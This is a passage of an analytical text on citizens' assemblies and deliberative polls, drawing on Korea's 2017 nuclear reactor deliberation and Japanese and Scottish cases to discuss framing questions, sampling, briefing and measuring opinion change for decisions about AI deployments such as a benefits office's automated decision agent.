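South Korea had 24 reactors and argued about two, but one city may use dozens of AI systems and cannot assemble several hundred people for each. The city could ask about a whole class of systems, but the question would then lose the precision that made the reactor vote easy to carry out. It is usually better to ask about one typical deployment whose conditions other agencies can copy.

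AI systems also change within months, so a verdict on one version may have little bearing on the next. It helps to ask what a system should be allowed to do, because the power to refuse someone a loan is the same whichever model is used. The verdict also needs an expiry date, which would be impractical for a decision to build a reactor because it could lapse halfway through construction.

Private firms make many of the decisions about deploying AI. The closest Korean precedent concerns Starfield, a large shopping mall that a subsidiary of the retail group Shinsegae wanted to open in Changwon. Local traders feared for their business, and the city put the matter to a citizen body. According to Joo and colleagues, people disputed from the start whether a private company's mall was a proper subject for such a body. In the end 71 per cent of participants favoured the mall, so the case does not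 show how the company would have responded to a refusal. A government can act on a citizen body's verdict about an AI system when it buys the system or has to license it. Otherwise the citizens are advising a company that may ignore them.

A decision about a reactor takes effect on one site under one government, but if a country forbids an AI service, its residents might still use it from a server abroad. A citizen body should know this before it recommends a ban.

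Some decisions are much easier to reverse than others. An office can switch off software in an afternoon if it still employs people who know how to do the work, but once they have left, replacing them may take years. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Citizens need to consider choices like these before they are made, because afterwards they may be unable to change the outcome.

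### Good, doubtful and poor fits

Joo and colleagues, looking ahead, suggest citizen deliberation on a robot tax and on the ethics of robots and AI. A robot tax could work if a finance ministry put forward particular rates and a date for legislation. "The ethics of AI" is a theme with no decision attached, like the very wide remit that Ireland's parliamentary committee proposed for an assembly. The same conditions separate some of the current disputes:

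| Dispute | Who can act | Main difficulty | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public agency's use of an AI system | The agency | Suppliers change the system | Good |
| Permission for a local data centre | The planning authority | Many objections concern AI in general | Good, if the question stays local |
| Police use of face recognition | Police, ministers and parliament | "Face recognition" covers several different uses | Doubtful |
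| The pace of frontier AI development | No single body | No agreed options or measure | Poor |

A local data centre is the closest thing in AI to a nuclear reactor, because it is a large building at a known address, with local drawbacks and an authority that can refuse permission. Residents can weigh the jobs and tax income against the demand for power and water. They cannot settle whether the world should build more powerful AI, because a company they turn away can build in the next region.

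Police face recognition could go from a doubtful topic to a good one if the sponsor split it into separate uses. Comparing a photograph of a burglar with pictures of people already convicted is very different from scanning everyone who walks through a station. A police force might ask whether to renew a one-year trial of live cameras at named places, and under what rules. If it asks whether people are for or against the technology, participants will be voting on different uses of it.

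Frontier development means building the most capable general-purpose models. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree even about how to measure its pace, so citizens cannot sensibly choose a number for that pace, and no government could enforce one on every lab. Citizens could still advise their own government on what to seek in negotiations, for example how much delay to new medicines they would accept in exchange for more safety testing.

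### Writing the question: a benefits office

A hypothetical regional benefits office decides about 30,000 disability claims a year, and claimants wait five months on average. The office already uses an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to read the medical evidence and draft each decision. An officer then checks and signs it. The supplier now offers a contract that would let the agent issue decisions without a signature, and the director must accept or decline it by 30 June. Disability groups fear wrongful refusals, and the supplier says its agent makes fewer mistakes than the officers.

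The director's first draft reads: "How can our region use AI responsibly in public services?" Participants could spend four weekends on this and recommend transparency, fairness and human oversight, all of which the director could claim to be providing already. A workable version asks who should sign the decision on a disability claim:

- Option A: An officer signs every decision, and the agent only drafts. This is the present practice.
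- Option B: The agent may approve claims by itself. An officer decides every claim that the agent would refuse or grant only in part.
- Option C: The agent may approve and refuse claims by itself. Anyone it refuses can have an officer decide the claim afresh within 14 days.

The winning option expires after 12 months, and the office returns to option A unless the director renews it after publishing figures on waiting times, errors and appeals. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the director carries out this review immediately.

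The director can carry out any of the three, and the contract sets the deadline. The options also differ in who bears the effects of mistakes and delay, which is a matter of values. Under A, everyone waits. Under B, the agent's errors mostly cost the public money, because it can wrongly approve a claim but not wrongly refuse one. Under C, some of the errors fall on disabled people, and the most ill may be least able to ask for a second decision.

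Ko's warning about extremes applies here, since option B is in the middle and so has an advantage it may not deserve. The organisers can deal with this by having participants choose within each pair (A or B, B or C, A or C), so that neither option is the middle one. Because the three options lie on a single scale from less automation to more, one will very probably beat both others, and the director will avoid the ministry's problem of two packages with almost equal support.

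Some participants will ask why the office does not hire more officers, which could shorten the wait without giving the agent any new power. The director has no budget for this, so it cannot be a fourth option. The briefing should say so, and participants should be free to recommend more hiring to the ministry that sets the budget.

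## Selecting the participants

A lottery determines whom the organisers approach about the benefits office's question, but those people then choose whether to answer the phone, agree to take part and turn up. Each choice can make the group less like the population it came from.

A lottery represents the public better than an open invitation, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that a good stratified random sample probably does so better than a low-turnout vote. The quality of the sample depends on how many people drop out and whether they differ from those who stay.

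Two Japanese exercises are useful comparisons for the Korean deliberation. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, Japan's government commissioned a national deliberative poll on how much electricity should come from nuclear power by 2030. In 2019, researchers in Shizuoka prefecture held a smaller event, modelled on a deliberative poll, on whose consent should be required to restart the Hamaoka nuclear plant.

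| | Korea, 2017 | Japan, 2012 | Hamaoka, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 20,006 | 6,849 | 2,052 of 5,000 approached |
| Agreed to take part | 5,981 (30%) | About 300 (4%) | 339 (17%) |
| Took part | 471 | 285 | 65 in the room, 51 online |

### How the Committee filled 500 seats

The Committee first divided South Korea's adults by region, sex and age group. Participedia counts 16 regions, which gives 160 strata when combined with two sexes and five age groups. Each stratum got telephone interviews in proportion to its size.

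According to Joo and colleagues, 5,981 people told the interviewers they would take part, but the organisers lost 934 of them to wrong numbers, changes of mind and refusals to talk again. That left 5,047 volunteers, about ten for every seat. The Committee divided them into 30 strata by sex, age group and opinion on the reactors. In the first wave, 36.6 per cent had wanted to resume construction, 27.6 per cent had wanted to stop it and 35.8 per cent had been undecided, so the Committee gave these groups 184, 138 and 178 seats. It did not use region as a category this time, so no city or province had a fixed number of seats.

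Of the 500 people chosen, 22 missed the orientation and seven more missed the final forum. Losing only 29 people is a very good result for a month-long programme.

Both camps tried to influence who was selected. Supporters of the reactors asked the Committee to exclude officials and members of campaign groups, to make allowances for people with jobs, and to recruit from those who paid property tax. That last condition would have removed most tenants and many young people. Opponents asked the Committee to leave the reactor question out of the first survey. Without it, the Committee could not have matched the participants to the public by opinion. The Committee rejected the property-tax condition and the opponents' request.

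Two years later Joo and colleagues interviewed a participant, a moderator and a professional mediator, and all three thought the group had been representative. The moderator remembered some participants who had worked in the nuclear industry, but none who tried to organise the others. These accounts are reassuring about how participants behaved in the hall, but the three interviewees could not have seen who was missing from the group.

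### Who came in Japan

The official account of the 2012 poll is *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査 調査報告書* (2012), by an executive committee under Sone Yasunori of Keio University. Interviewers dialled random telephone numbers in July and invited respondents to a forum in Tokyo on 4 and 5 August. The organisers sent briefing material to about 300 volunteers. Of these, 286 came and one left early.

The telephone sample was skewed towards older people even before anyone turned down the invitation. Only 3.7 per cent of the 6,849 respondents were in their twenties, compared with about one in eight adults in Japan, and nearly half were 60 or older. The people who then travelled to Tokyo included a higher share of men and people with jobs, and a lower share of housewives, than the telephone sample, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Poll on Japan's Energy and Environmental Policy Options* (2012).

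The excess of men probably did little harm, because an imbalance in sex, age or occupation distorts a result only to the extent that the groups disagree. In the telephone survey, 72.8 per cent of women and 61.5 per cent of men put safety first when choosing between energy sources, or 67.5 per cent overall. If the forum had contained two men for every woman, and each sex had answered as it did on the telephone, 65.3 per cent would have put safety first, about two points lower.

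A more serious worry is that people willing to spend an August weekend on nuclear power may think differently from others of the same age and sex. About 96 per cent of the people who answered the telephone survey did not take part, so Fishkin, who helped to supervise the poll, went too far in calling the participants a highly representative, scientifically constructed microcosm of the Japanese public. The organisers could also do little to correct any imbalance, because they had about 300 volunteers for about 300 places and could not choose among them, as the Committee could five years later.

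For the Hamaoka event, the researchers drew 5,000 names from the electoral rolls of 35 municipalities. The 339 people who agreed to take part could say whether they preferred to meet in person or online, and the researchers then adjusted the two groups to make them similar. The 65 who met in person were 35 men and 30 women with an average age of 56, which is not unusual for Japan. Only 116 people took part in person or online, about a third of the volunteers and 2.3 per cent of the original 5,000. In Korea, 94 per cent of those chosen stayed to the end. The difference is probably due in part to the Korean government's promise to act on the result, whereas the Hamaoka event was a research project.

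### What matching by opinion repairs

If opponents of a reactor are twice as likely to volunteer as its supporters, a plain lottery among the volunteers will over-represent opponents, even if the people chosen match the population by age and sex. Reserving seats for each opinion in proportion to its share in the first survey prevents this. Its most useful effect may be to make it harder for the losing side to claim that the organisers chose participants to get the result they wanted.

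Matching can make volunteers resemble the people who stayed at home only in the characteristics used for matching. All 178 undecided participants in Korea had agreed to spend part of their autumn on the subject, and an undecided person with no interest in it might have responded quite differently to the same briefing. Matching also reproduces any errors in the first survey. If the Japanese organisers had matched their participants to the telephone sample, they would have reserved only about ten of the 285 places for people in their twenties.

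Allocating seats in proportion to survey opinion is harder to defend when one side starts far ahead. In the first survey on the Starfield mall in Changwon, 61.3 per cent of respondents were for it, 22.1 per cent against and 16.6 per cent undecided. Opponents repeatedly asked for equal numbers of participants from each group, but the organisers kept to the survey proportions. The final count was 71.2 per cent for, 25.0 against and 3.7 undecided. Joo and colleagues doubt whether proportional seats are the right form of representation when interests conflict so sharply and the first survey is so uneven.

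The opponents had a point about discussion, because a typical group of ten in Changwon would have had about two people who opposed the mall and six who supported it. Supporters would have done most of the talking. Equal thirds would have balanced the groups, but a simple count of the final answers would have greatly exaggerated the opposition in the city. Organisers can avoid both problems by seating equal numbers from each camp and weighting each camp's answers by its share of the population. However, weighting is hard to explain to people who expect one person to have one vote.

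### The margin of error and what it leaves out

The margin of error measures only the luck of the draw. For a group that divides in any proportion, not just evenly, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of the group that gave an answer and *n* is the number of people in it. For the published Korean result, *p* is 0.595 and *n* is 471. The square root comes to 0.0226, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.044, or about 4.4 points either way. For an assembly of 40 that divides evenly, *p* is 0.5, the square root is 0.079 and the margin is about 15 points.

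Forty people are about as imprecise a guide to the opinion of a city as to that of a whole country, because the margin of error hardly depends on the size of the population.

If the public is evenly split on a proposal, a random sample of 40 people will usually include between 14 and 26 supporters. A vote of 24 to 16 in favour (60 per cent) in an assembly of 40 is therefore poor evidence that most of the public would agree. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when the majority reaches about 27 to 13, so a sponsor that wants to present a small assembly's vote as the public's considered view should ask for a two-thirds majority. It could also run several groups in parallel, as in the German planning cells. Ten cells of 25 make 250 people, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, though the true figure is somewhat larger because people who talk together influence one another.

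The formula also takes no account of refusals. It would give the same 4.4 points for 471 people drawn by lot from the membership of an anti-nuclear group. The error that refusals cause follows a different rule:

error = (share who refuse) × (support among volunteers − support among refusers)

Here "support among refusers" means the support they would have shown after going through the same programme. Nobody can observe that, but the rule shows how large a difference would change a result. About 70 per cent of the Korean respondents refused. If volunteers ended up 5 points more favourable to the reactors than refusers would have been, the published figure was 3.5 points too high, and surveying 100,000 people instead of 20,000 would not have reduced that error.

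The 59.5 per cent would have become a tie only if the refusers had finished at about 46 per cent, nearly 14 points below the volunteers. The Committee had already matched the participants to the public by opening opinion, so almost all of that gap would have had to come from refusers reacting differently to the same month of study, which is possible but not very likely. A result of 53 per cent would have been much less secure, because a gap of about 4 points would have produced a tie. In Japan, where about 96 per cent stayed away, the result would have been off by nearly the whole of any difference between volunteers and refusers.

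### Seats for the people next door

Supporters of the Korean reactors wanted to add about 150 residents from within 5 kilometres of the site to the participants. Opponents objected, and also rejected a proposed visit to the site. The Committee refused to add the residents because it was gathering the opinion of the whole country, and they would have given one small area too much weight.

Some arithmetic supports the refusal. If residents had taken 150 of the 500 seats and voted as a bloc, and the other 350 people had divided as the real participants did, support for resuming construction could have been anywhere from 42 to 72 per cent. The outcome would have depended on how close to the plant people had to live to count as residents. Many who lived close to it wanted the jobs, while people 25 kilometres away shared the danger of a serious accident but probably few of the benefits. An exact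 cross-section of the country would have given the 4 million people within 30 kilometres fewer than 40 of the 471 places.

But residents bear a risk that most of the country does not, and a national majority can easily overlook them. Joo and colleagues think future organisers should consider whether to include people with a direct stake, and in what proportion. Organisers can include them in three main ways.

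The Committee relied on testimony. It said the sourcebook, lectures and forum would present residents' views, and it showed participants a video with messages from people near the site and young people. One of the 12 speakers for stopping construction was a local resident. Testimony does not change the sample, but it works only if the organisers give it enough time, and it got almost none in the Korean sourcebook and lectures.

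Another option is a separate local body. In 2020 a government review committee asked 145 residents of the city of Gyeongju, including the three towns nearest the Wolsong nuclear plant, whether the plant should build more temporary storage for spent fuel. The committee found 81.4 per cent in favour, 11.0 per cent against and 7.6 per cent unsure (Moon Chaeseok, *Reexamination Committee Supports Wolseong Nuclear Power Plant MACSTOR Expansion by 81.4%*, 2020). Anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it left out the neighbouring city of Ulsan (Moon, *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*, 2020). The organisers replied that civic groups in Ulsan had boycotted the process, but accepted that Ulsan's citizens had a stake and that somebody should collect their views (Asia Economy, *Review Committee*, 2020). A local body gives neighbours a clear voice, but the choice of which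 areas to include may largely determine the result.

Reserving seats for local residents puts them in the same discussions as everyone else. The safest approach is for organisers to count the residents' answers separately, so that the reserved seats don't skew the national result and readers can see whether the two groups disagree.

The Hamaoka researchers asked participants whether the decision to restart the plant should rest with the host city, the wider area that might have to evacuate, or the distant cities that use the electricity. Seventeen of the 65 people present lived in the emergency planning zone, which extended 31 kilometres from the plant. Asking this first is sensible when nobody agrees on who is affected, though it takes time that a sponsor with a deadline may not have.

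### Choosing people for the benefits office

The director has to pick one of three options by 30 June and wants to be able to say that the region would make the same choice if properly informed. A jury of 24 is too small to support that claim. With 200 people the margin of error is about 7 points, so a result of 58 to 42 would be fairly convincing. If the office can afford only 40 people, the director should treat their vote as advice unless at least 27 agree.

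If the response rate is as low as it was for the Hamaoka event, the organisers will need to approach about 8,600 people to fill 200 places. They should approach more, because they need spare volunteers to correct imbalances. Age, sex and district are obvious categories for matching. Few residents will have an opinion on this contract, so the first survey could ask whether they would trust a computer to decide a benefit claim, and the organisers could also match on the answers.

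Claimants have the strongest case for extra seats, because they are the people the agent would wrongly refuse under option C. Suppose the region has a million adults. With about 30,000 claims a year, an ordinary sample of 200 would include only about six recent claimants. In practice there would be fewer, because severely ill people are more likely to decline a weekend of meetings.

The organisers could add 40 people, drawn by lot from everyone who claimed in the past year, including people the office turned down. With 24 discussion groups of ten, nearly every group would have at least one claimant. The office would post the invitations itself, so the organisers would learn the names only of people who replied. Choosing claimants by lot is better than asking disability groups to nominate them, because claimants disagree among themselves. For example, someone who has waited five months may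 well prefer a fast decision by software, with a right to a second decision, to a slow decision by an officer.

The organisers should count the 40 claimants' votes separately and publish both results. The director could promise beforehand to follow the regional sample unless it chose option C and at least 27 of the 40 claimants voted for option B instead. This would let claimants veto the option that exposes them most, while leaving the rest of the choice to the region. If they vetoed it, the region might have to pay for more officers' time than its sample wanted, and the director should say so before anyone votes.

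The organisers should pay for carers and transport, provide sign-language interpreters and let people join from home, as 51 of the Hamaoka participants did. Some of the most seriously ill claimants will still be unable to take part. Disability groups can speak for them as witnesses if the programme sets aside time for their testimony well before the final vote.

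## Briefing participants when experts disagree

Organisers must decide what participants will read and which speakers they will hear. Few participants know much about the subject beforehand, so most of what they discuss comes from the briefing.

A briefing can tilt the result even if everyone who prepares it is honest, because people respond to the wording, order and selection of information as well as to what it shows. Researchers call this a framing effect. In the Korean sourcebook, opponents of the reactors wrote that Japanese electricity prices rose by only 4 per cent for households and 16 per cent for industry between 2010 and 2014, while Japan was shutting its nuclear plants. The Korean Nuclear Society replied that the true increases were 25 and 38 per cent. The opponents had used prices converted into US dollars, and the yen had lost value over that period. Japanese customers pay in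 yen, so the lower figures hid most of the increase. The society called this deliberate, but international tables often give prices in dollars, and an honest author could easily have copied one.

### How much a briefing moves opinion

Three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, give an idea of how much opinion changes during the briefing. The juries met in Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, where a developer was proposing one; and Aberfeldy, which already had a large one (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021, *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*).

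On the first Saturday, an academic gave an overview of energy and climate change. Two pairs of witnesses then argued for and against wind power and wind farms. Two or three weeks later, the jurors met again to deliberate and agree on principles for deciding about wind farms. All 47 jurors filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of each day. On the scales below, zero is neutral and a higher score is more favourable to wind.

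| Average score | Start of day 1 | End of day 1 | Start of day 2 | End of day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |
| Wind farms in the locality (−14 to 14) | 0.17 | −2.19 | −2.00 | −2.53 |
| Planning of wind farms (−14 to 14) | 3.85 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

Support fell on every scale, and between 76 and 87 per cent of the fall came on the first day, when the jurors heard the witnesses.

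Opinion moved in one direction even though the witnesses were balanced, but this need not mean bias. Most jurors began slightly in favour of wind power, and people who hear an equally strong case on each side tend to move towards the middle. Thompson and colleagues also think the jurors became more sceptical because they found the issues more complicated than they had expected. A sponsor whose proposal starts out popular should expect to lose some support even after a fair briefing.

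Nearly the same briefing had very different effects in the three towns. On energy policy, the Helensburgh average fell from 0.43 to −6.57 in a day, while Aberfeldy's fell only from 4.28 to 3.22. Most of the people who did not attend in Helensburgh had been moderate supporters of wind power, and the one juror there who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". The effect of a briefing therefore depends partly on who attends.

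The researchers studied only 47 jurors and had no comparison group that went without the briefing. The briefing also came first, when opinions may be easiest to change. But Thompson and colleagues cite citizens' assemblies in Canada whose members held discussions both before and after the information session, and the information still had the most influence. They also cite an Irish exercise from 2011 in which people who received the information packs but did not discuss them changed their minds less than those who did both. People probably study a briefing harder when they know they will have to defend an opinion afterwards.

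Learning about a subject does not always move opinion in the same direction. Matsui (2020) compared deliberative polls on nuclear power in Japan and Korea. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose in Japan's 2012 poll, while support for finishing two reactors rose in Korea's 2017 poll. The questions and briefings differed, and Japan held its poll the year after the Fukushima accident.

### The dispute over the sourcebook

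The Committee let each camp write its own chapter of the Korean sourcebook and reversed the order of the chapters in half the copies. If readers favour whichever case they read first, that advantage cancels out across the group. Reversing the order cannot make up for a misleading or badly written chapter.

The Committee had planned for experts from each camp to draft a chapter and comment on the other side's draft. Outside experts would then verify both chapters, and the Committee would review the result for fairness. According to Joo and colleagues, three meetings with the two camps failed to produce agreement on the contents. The camps were also supposed to nominate the outside experts together, but the Citizen Movement, the coalition against the reactors, refused to let anyone verify the arguments in its chapter. As a compromise, the Committee chose ten experts from lists supplied by three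 national science and engineering bodies, and asked them to check only the data and the sources. Such a limited check can achieve little. For example, it would have found no mistake in the dollar prices, because they matched their source.

On 15 September, the day before the orientation, the Citizen Movement held a press conference and threatened to withdraw. It said that the Committee had gone back on the agreed rules for the sourcebook and was no longer neutral. The delegation for the reactors denied this. It said that both camps had settled the rules at a meeting on 8 September, and asked the Committee to publish the minutes and recording of that meeting.

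The nuclear society gave its account of the fact-checking on 28 September, when the Committee released the sourcebook. It said the camps had agreed to put an objection in a footnote if they could not settle a disputed passage. By its account, its own side had accepted each of its opponents' objections or allowed a footnote, while the opponents had accepted 2 of the society's 19 objections, put 5 in footnotes and ignored 12.

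The Citizen Movement had its own complaints. It set up a team to check the other side's claims, and said afterwards that none had been settled during the three days in Cheonan. It also thought that the material should have started by explaining what a power station is, and that the case against the reactors needed more time because the public knew it less well.

The delegation also accused the Citizen Movement of rewriting almost half its chapter after reading the opposing one, which it compared to resitting an exam with the answers in hand. The official verification committee supported the main part of this charge in its report, finding that the Citizen Movement had submitted its text late and changed it after seeing its opponents' version, and that the Committee had no legal means of preventing this.

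The society's figure of 12 is the number of its requests that opponents refused, not all of which concerned errors. The society published its objections to 15 passages and asked for nearly all of them to be deleted. It was right about the Japanese prices. But it also wanted to remove quotations from Svetlana Alexievich's *Voices from Chernobyl*, including a father's account of his daughter's death, on the grounds that the book was a novel (it is a collection of interviews) and that nobody had proved a link between the death and the accident.

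*Technical issues and engagement processes* (Reedy, Anderson and Nowlin, 2023) summarises warnings from researchers against privileging scientific and technical language in public forums, because citizens can contribute useful arguments of other kinds. A quotation from a grieving father, for example, can help people understand what an accident would mean, but not how likely one is, so it is best placed next to an estimate of that probability.

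### Twenty-two hours or five and a half

Another disputed passage concerned how long it would take to evacuate people after an accident. The chapter against the reactors stated that there might be only seven hours to get away. It cited a simulation by a body called the Nuclear Safety Research Institute, in which it took more than 22 hours to clear everyone from within 20 kilometres of the Kori plant, next to Shin-Gori. The nuclear society pointed to an estimate of five and a half hours by the operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power. It set out the assumptions side by side:

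| | Institute | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who leaves | Everyone within 20 km | Everyone within 10 km, and 20 per cent of residents out to 16 km |
| People | 1.7 million | 158,000 |
| Vehicles | 566,667 cars, with three people in each | 47,860 cars, buses, ambulances and trains |
| Control of main roads | None | Yes, tighter after two hours |
| Time needed | 22 hours | 5 hours 30 minutes |

By the operator's figure, everyone escapes with an hour and a half to spare, but by the institute's, a great many people are still on the road when the seven hours are up.

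The gap comes mainly from the number of people who leave. In the institute's analysis, about 12 times as many vehicles were on the road and they took four times as long to leave, so traffic control cannot explain most of the gap. The comparison is rough because a larger area also has more roads out of it.

The society argued that the institute's scenario was unrealistic. Under the official plan, people within 5 kilometres of the plant leave first, before any radiation escapes, and others follow only where forecasts show they need to. The society also said that the institute had simulated only the city of Busan but counted the population of the whole emergency zone, which would inflate the estimated evacuation time. However, Japan's government evacuated a 20-kilometre zone around Fukushima in 2011. The operator's estimate also assumes that most people living between 10 and 16 kilometres away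 will stay at home.

The society asked for the 22-hour figure to be deleted, but the table would have been much more useful to participants than either number alone. Although few of them could check a traffic simulation, they could all consider whether they would stay at home after an accident at a reactor 12 kilometres away.

### The row over who could speak

The Citizen Movement also objected to some of the speakers on the other side. At its request, the Committee wrote to two ministries on 20 September, asking them to keep government-funded research institutes and the operator out of the campaign for the reactors. The delegation for the reactors refused four days later. It said that Korea's nuclear industry was mostly public enterprises and government institutes, so the ban would leave it with nobody qualified to speak. It said that unless the Committee gave way, it would have to cancel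 or postpone two regional debates, a televised debate and the recording of its video lectures, all planned for that week. The delegation also complained that the government was using a website to promote the nuclear phase-out during the deliberation.

One regional debate took place without the nuclear side. The Committee then decided that the institutes could take part after all, citing constitutional rights and Supreme Court rulings. The Citizen Movement protested again.

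The verification committee thought the speakers at the forum in Cheonan were badly matched. Of the ten who spoke for the reactors, three came from the operator and seven from universities and research institutes, and nearly all were nuclear specialists. Of the 12 who spoke against the reactors, six were academics, four came from civic groups and political organisations, one was a financial analyst and one was a local resident. The verification committee said the Committee had made a serious error by not correcting this in advance. The result favoured the side with more expertise, so the imbalance left it open to doubt.

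A participant whom Joo and colleagues interviewed saw the same speakers differently, finding it inappropriate that everyone speaking for the reactors had a stake in them and approving of the variety on the other side. Both observations are accurate, since the people who know most about a reactor tend to work for the industry. Banning industry speakers would have deprived participants of information, including the operator's evacuation estimate. Organisers would do better to print each speaker's employer in the programme and pay for specialists for the side that has fewer.

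Even the nuclear bodies, which had won, were dissatisfied. In their 20 October statement accepting the result, they thanked the participants but regretted the use of unverified data and the limits on experts.

### The last speech before the vote

Organisers also have to think about what participants hear last. Kim and Yim traced the unexpected suggestions about local residents to a presentation just before the final survey. They reduced each written answer to keywords by hand, since Korean sentences often leave out the subject and software would misread them, and sorted the keywords into six groups. Nuclear power came up 485 times, renewable energy 268 times and local matters 189 times. Electricity supply, a central issue in the debates, came up only 123 times.

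The organisers had not published the closing presentations, but Lee Yu-jin had streamed hers on Facebook. She described residents near the Wolsong plant who had camped in protest for years, asking for help to move away from radioactive contamination. She also spoke about subcontracted workers exposed to radiation and communities disrupted by power lines.

Kim and Yim attribute the answers to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one has heard last, but their own counts suggest otherwise. Lee talked about harm from working reactors, so her speech should mainly have affected what people wanted if construction resumed. But 119 of the 189 local mentions concerned what to do if the reactors were cancelled, and 71 of those asked for compensation for residents. Among the mentions about resuming construction, only 19 asked for compensation for residents and two concerned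 power lines. The district had invited the reactors for the sake of jobs, so it would lose from cancellation, and participants could have worked this out without the speech.

The study also has no comparison group. Everyone heard the presentation, so nobody can tell what people would have written without it. The authors are not neutral. They presented the paper at a meeting of the Korean Nuclear Society, which had campaigned for the reactors, and their university's archive files it with the papers of its nuclear engineering department. They may still be right that last words matter, but this is weak evidence. If Lee's speech changed any votes, it presumably moved them towards cancelling the reactors, so the majority for finishing construction would have been larger without it.

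Organisers can test whether speaking order matters by dividing participants between two halls and reversing the order of the closing speeches in one. If they have only one hall, they can end with group discussion and allow no new material on the last day.

### What is harder about AI

The developer of an AI system usually holds most of the evidence about it, because it runs the tests, chooses the cases and decides which results to publish. Nuclear operators have a similar advantage, but the Korean operator calculated its evacuation time using a published American guideline, so its opponents could examine the method. A government can insist on disclosure when it buys an AI system, and can test the system on its own past cases before the participants meet. If the developer withholds something important, the briefing should list what is missing.

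Accurate figures can give opposite impressions. Suppose that police cameras scan 50,000 people a day at a railway station, of whom ten are wanted by the police. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, which produces nine correct alerts and 50 false ones. The supplier can truthfully say that 99.9 per cent of innocent people pass without an alert, and a civil liberties group can truthfully say that 85 per cent of the alerts are wrong. The second figure depends on how many wanted people use the station. If there were 100 and the system recognised 90, most of the alerts would be correct.

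Experts disagree much more about severe risks, such as people losing control of very advanced AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Wording had an even larger effect on their forecasts of progress. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A briefing that quotes only one of these dates will mislead participants about what experts think.

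Organisers who need such estimates should therefore ask every expert the same question, in the same words and over the same period, and print the experts' reasons beside their numbers. They should not average the numbers, because the average of 1 per cent and 40 per cent may be a figure that no expert believes. The briefing can leave these estimates out for most decisions about a particular deployment, including the station cameras.

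A supplier may replace its model halfway through an assembly, so each figure in a briefing also needs a date and the version of the system it describes. The organisers can issue an update, checked as carefully as the original, but should do so at the start of the last weekend rather than just before the vote. They can also ask participants for conditions that will still be usable after the supplier changes its software, such as "The police may use the cameras if at least half the alerts are correct."

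### Choosing how to brief

A commissioner has four main options, which can be combined.

A joint fact sheet lists what both camps accept and where they disagree, so that participants don't have to settle technical disputes themselves. The Korean verification committee thought the Committee had skipped this first step and so left participants dependent on each camp's communication strategy. The nuclear society had asked for a fact-checking committee as early as 3 August, before the camps began to fight over the sourcebook. Either camp can delay a joint sheet, as the 12 days lost in September showed, so it needs a deadline, after which the organisers print both versions of any passage still in dispute.

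Paired advocates are quicker to arrange, and neither camp can easily complain that nobody put its case. But the more skilful side has an advantage, and advocates rarely volunteer facts that hurt their case. A moderator from the Korean forum told Joo and colleagues that both camps withheld information their opponents could have used. The moderator doubted that neutral material would have solved this, because both camps would have had to trust it. Disputes over AI may also involve more than two positions, for example if a trade union accepts a system under conditions that neither the supplier nor the critics support.

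Letting participants choose some of the witnesses protects them from a sponsor who invites only friendly experts. But participants need to learn the basics first to know whom to ask for, and the organisers need time between sessions to find those witnesses. At a minimum, participants should get answers to everything they ask. The Korean participants posted 116 questions on their website, and some of the questions got a late reply or none. In Scotland, time ran out on the first day, so the witnesses answered the remaining questions in writing, and the jurors received the answers about a week before they met again.

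The easiest option is to state the assumptions beside each number, as in the evacuation table. The camps need only agree on what each of them assumed. This makes a booklet longer, so organisers should do it only for the figures on which the decision depends. It does not help when people disagree about values, or about whether to include a father's testimony.

A sensible order would be to send out the fact sheet with its assumptions first, then hear the advocates, and then hear any witnesses the participants request. Somebody also has to supervise the process. International IDEA's *Deliberative engagement* (2025), a guide for parliaments, asks organisers to consider who could serve on a steering group and what range of evidence is relevant. In the Scottish research, a board that included both supporters and opponents of wind farms oversaw an independent group that wrote the jurors' handbook.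 This arrangement was easier there than it would have been in Korea, because no wind farm depended on the juries' answers.

Participants' ratings are a poor test of a briefing. In 2020, after a Korean deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, 96.1 per cent of participants said the materials had been helpful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal" of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. But people can find a booklet helpful without knowing what it left out. Before printing a briefing, organisers should ask a few people from each camp to mark every sentence they consider unfair, and pay particular attention to any that both camps mark.

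## Measuring how opinions changed and what the change shows

Fishkin has called the change in participants' policy attitudes the "punchline" of a deliberative poll. The nuclear polls give little evidence that participants who changed their minds had learned something, or that the side they moved towards had the better case.

### The Korean result, wave by wave

The Committee asked about the reactors in three of its four waves. These are the percentages it published:

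| | Resume | Stop | Undecided | Lead for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, by telephone | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 9.0 |
| Third wave, on arrival at the forum | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 14.0 |
| Fourth wave, at the end of the forum | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 | 17.8 |
| Fourth wave, forced to choose | 59.5 | 40.5 | Not offered | 19.0 |

The lead grew by 5 points between the telephone call and the forum, by about 4 during the forum and by one more when the Committee removed the undecided option. On the day of the result, a campaign group formed to save nuclear power said the rising support for the reactors showed how much accurate information mattered. But support for stopping construction also rose in every wave, because undecided people were choosing sides.

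### Changing sides and making up one's mind

Joo and colleagues report how individual participants moved between the first wave and the fourth, before the Committee forced a choice. The cells they leave out follow from the totals:

| First wave | Resume in fourth wave | Stop in fourth wave | Undecided in fourth wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 161 | 10 | 2 | 173 |
| Stop | 23 | 108 | 6 | 137 |
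| Undecided | 81 | 73 | 7 | 161 |
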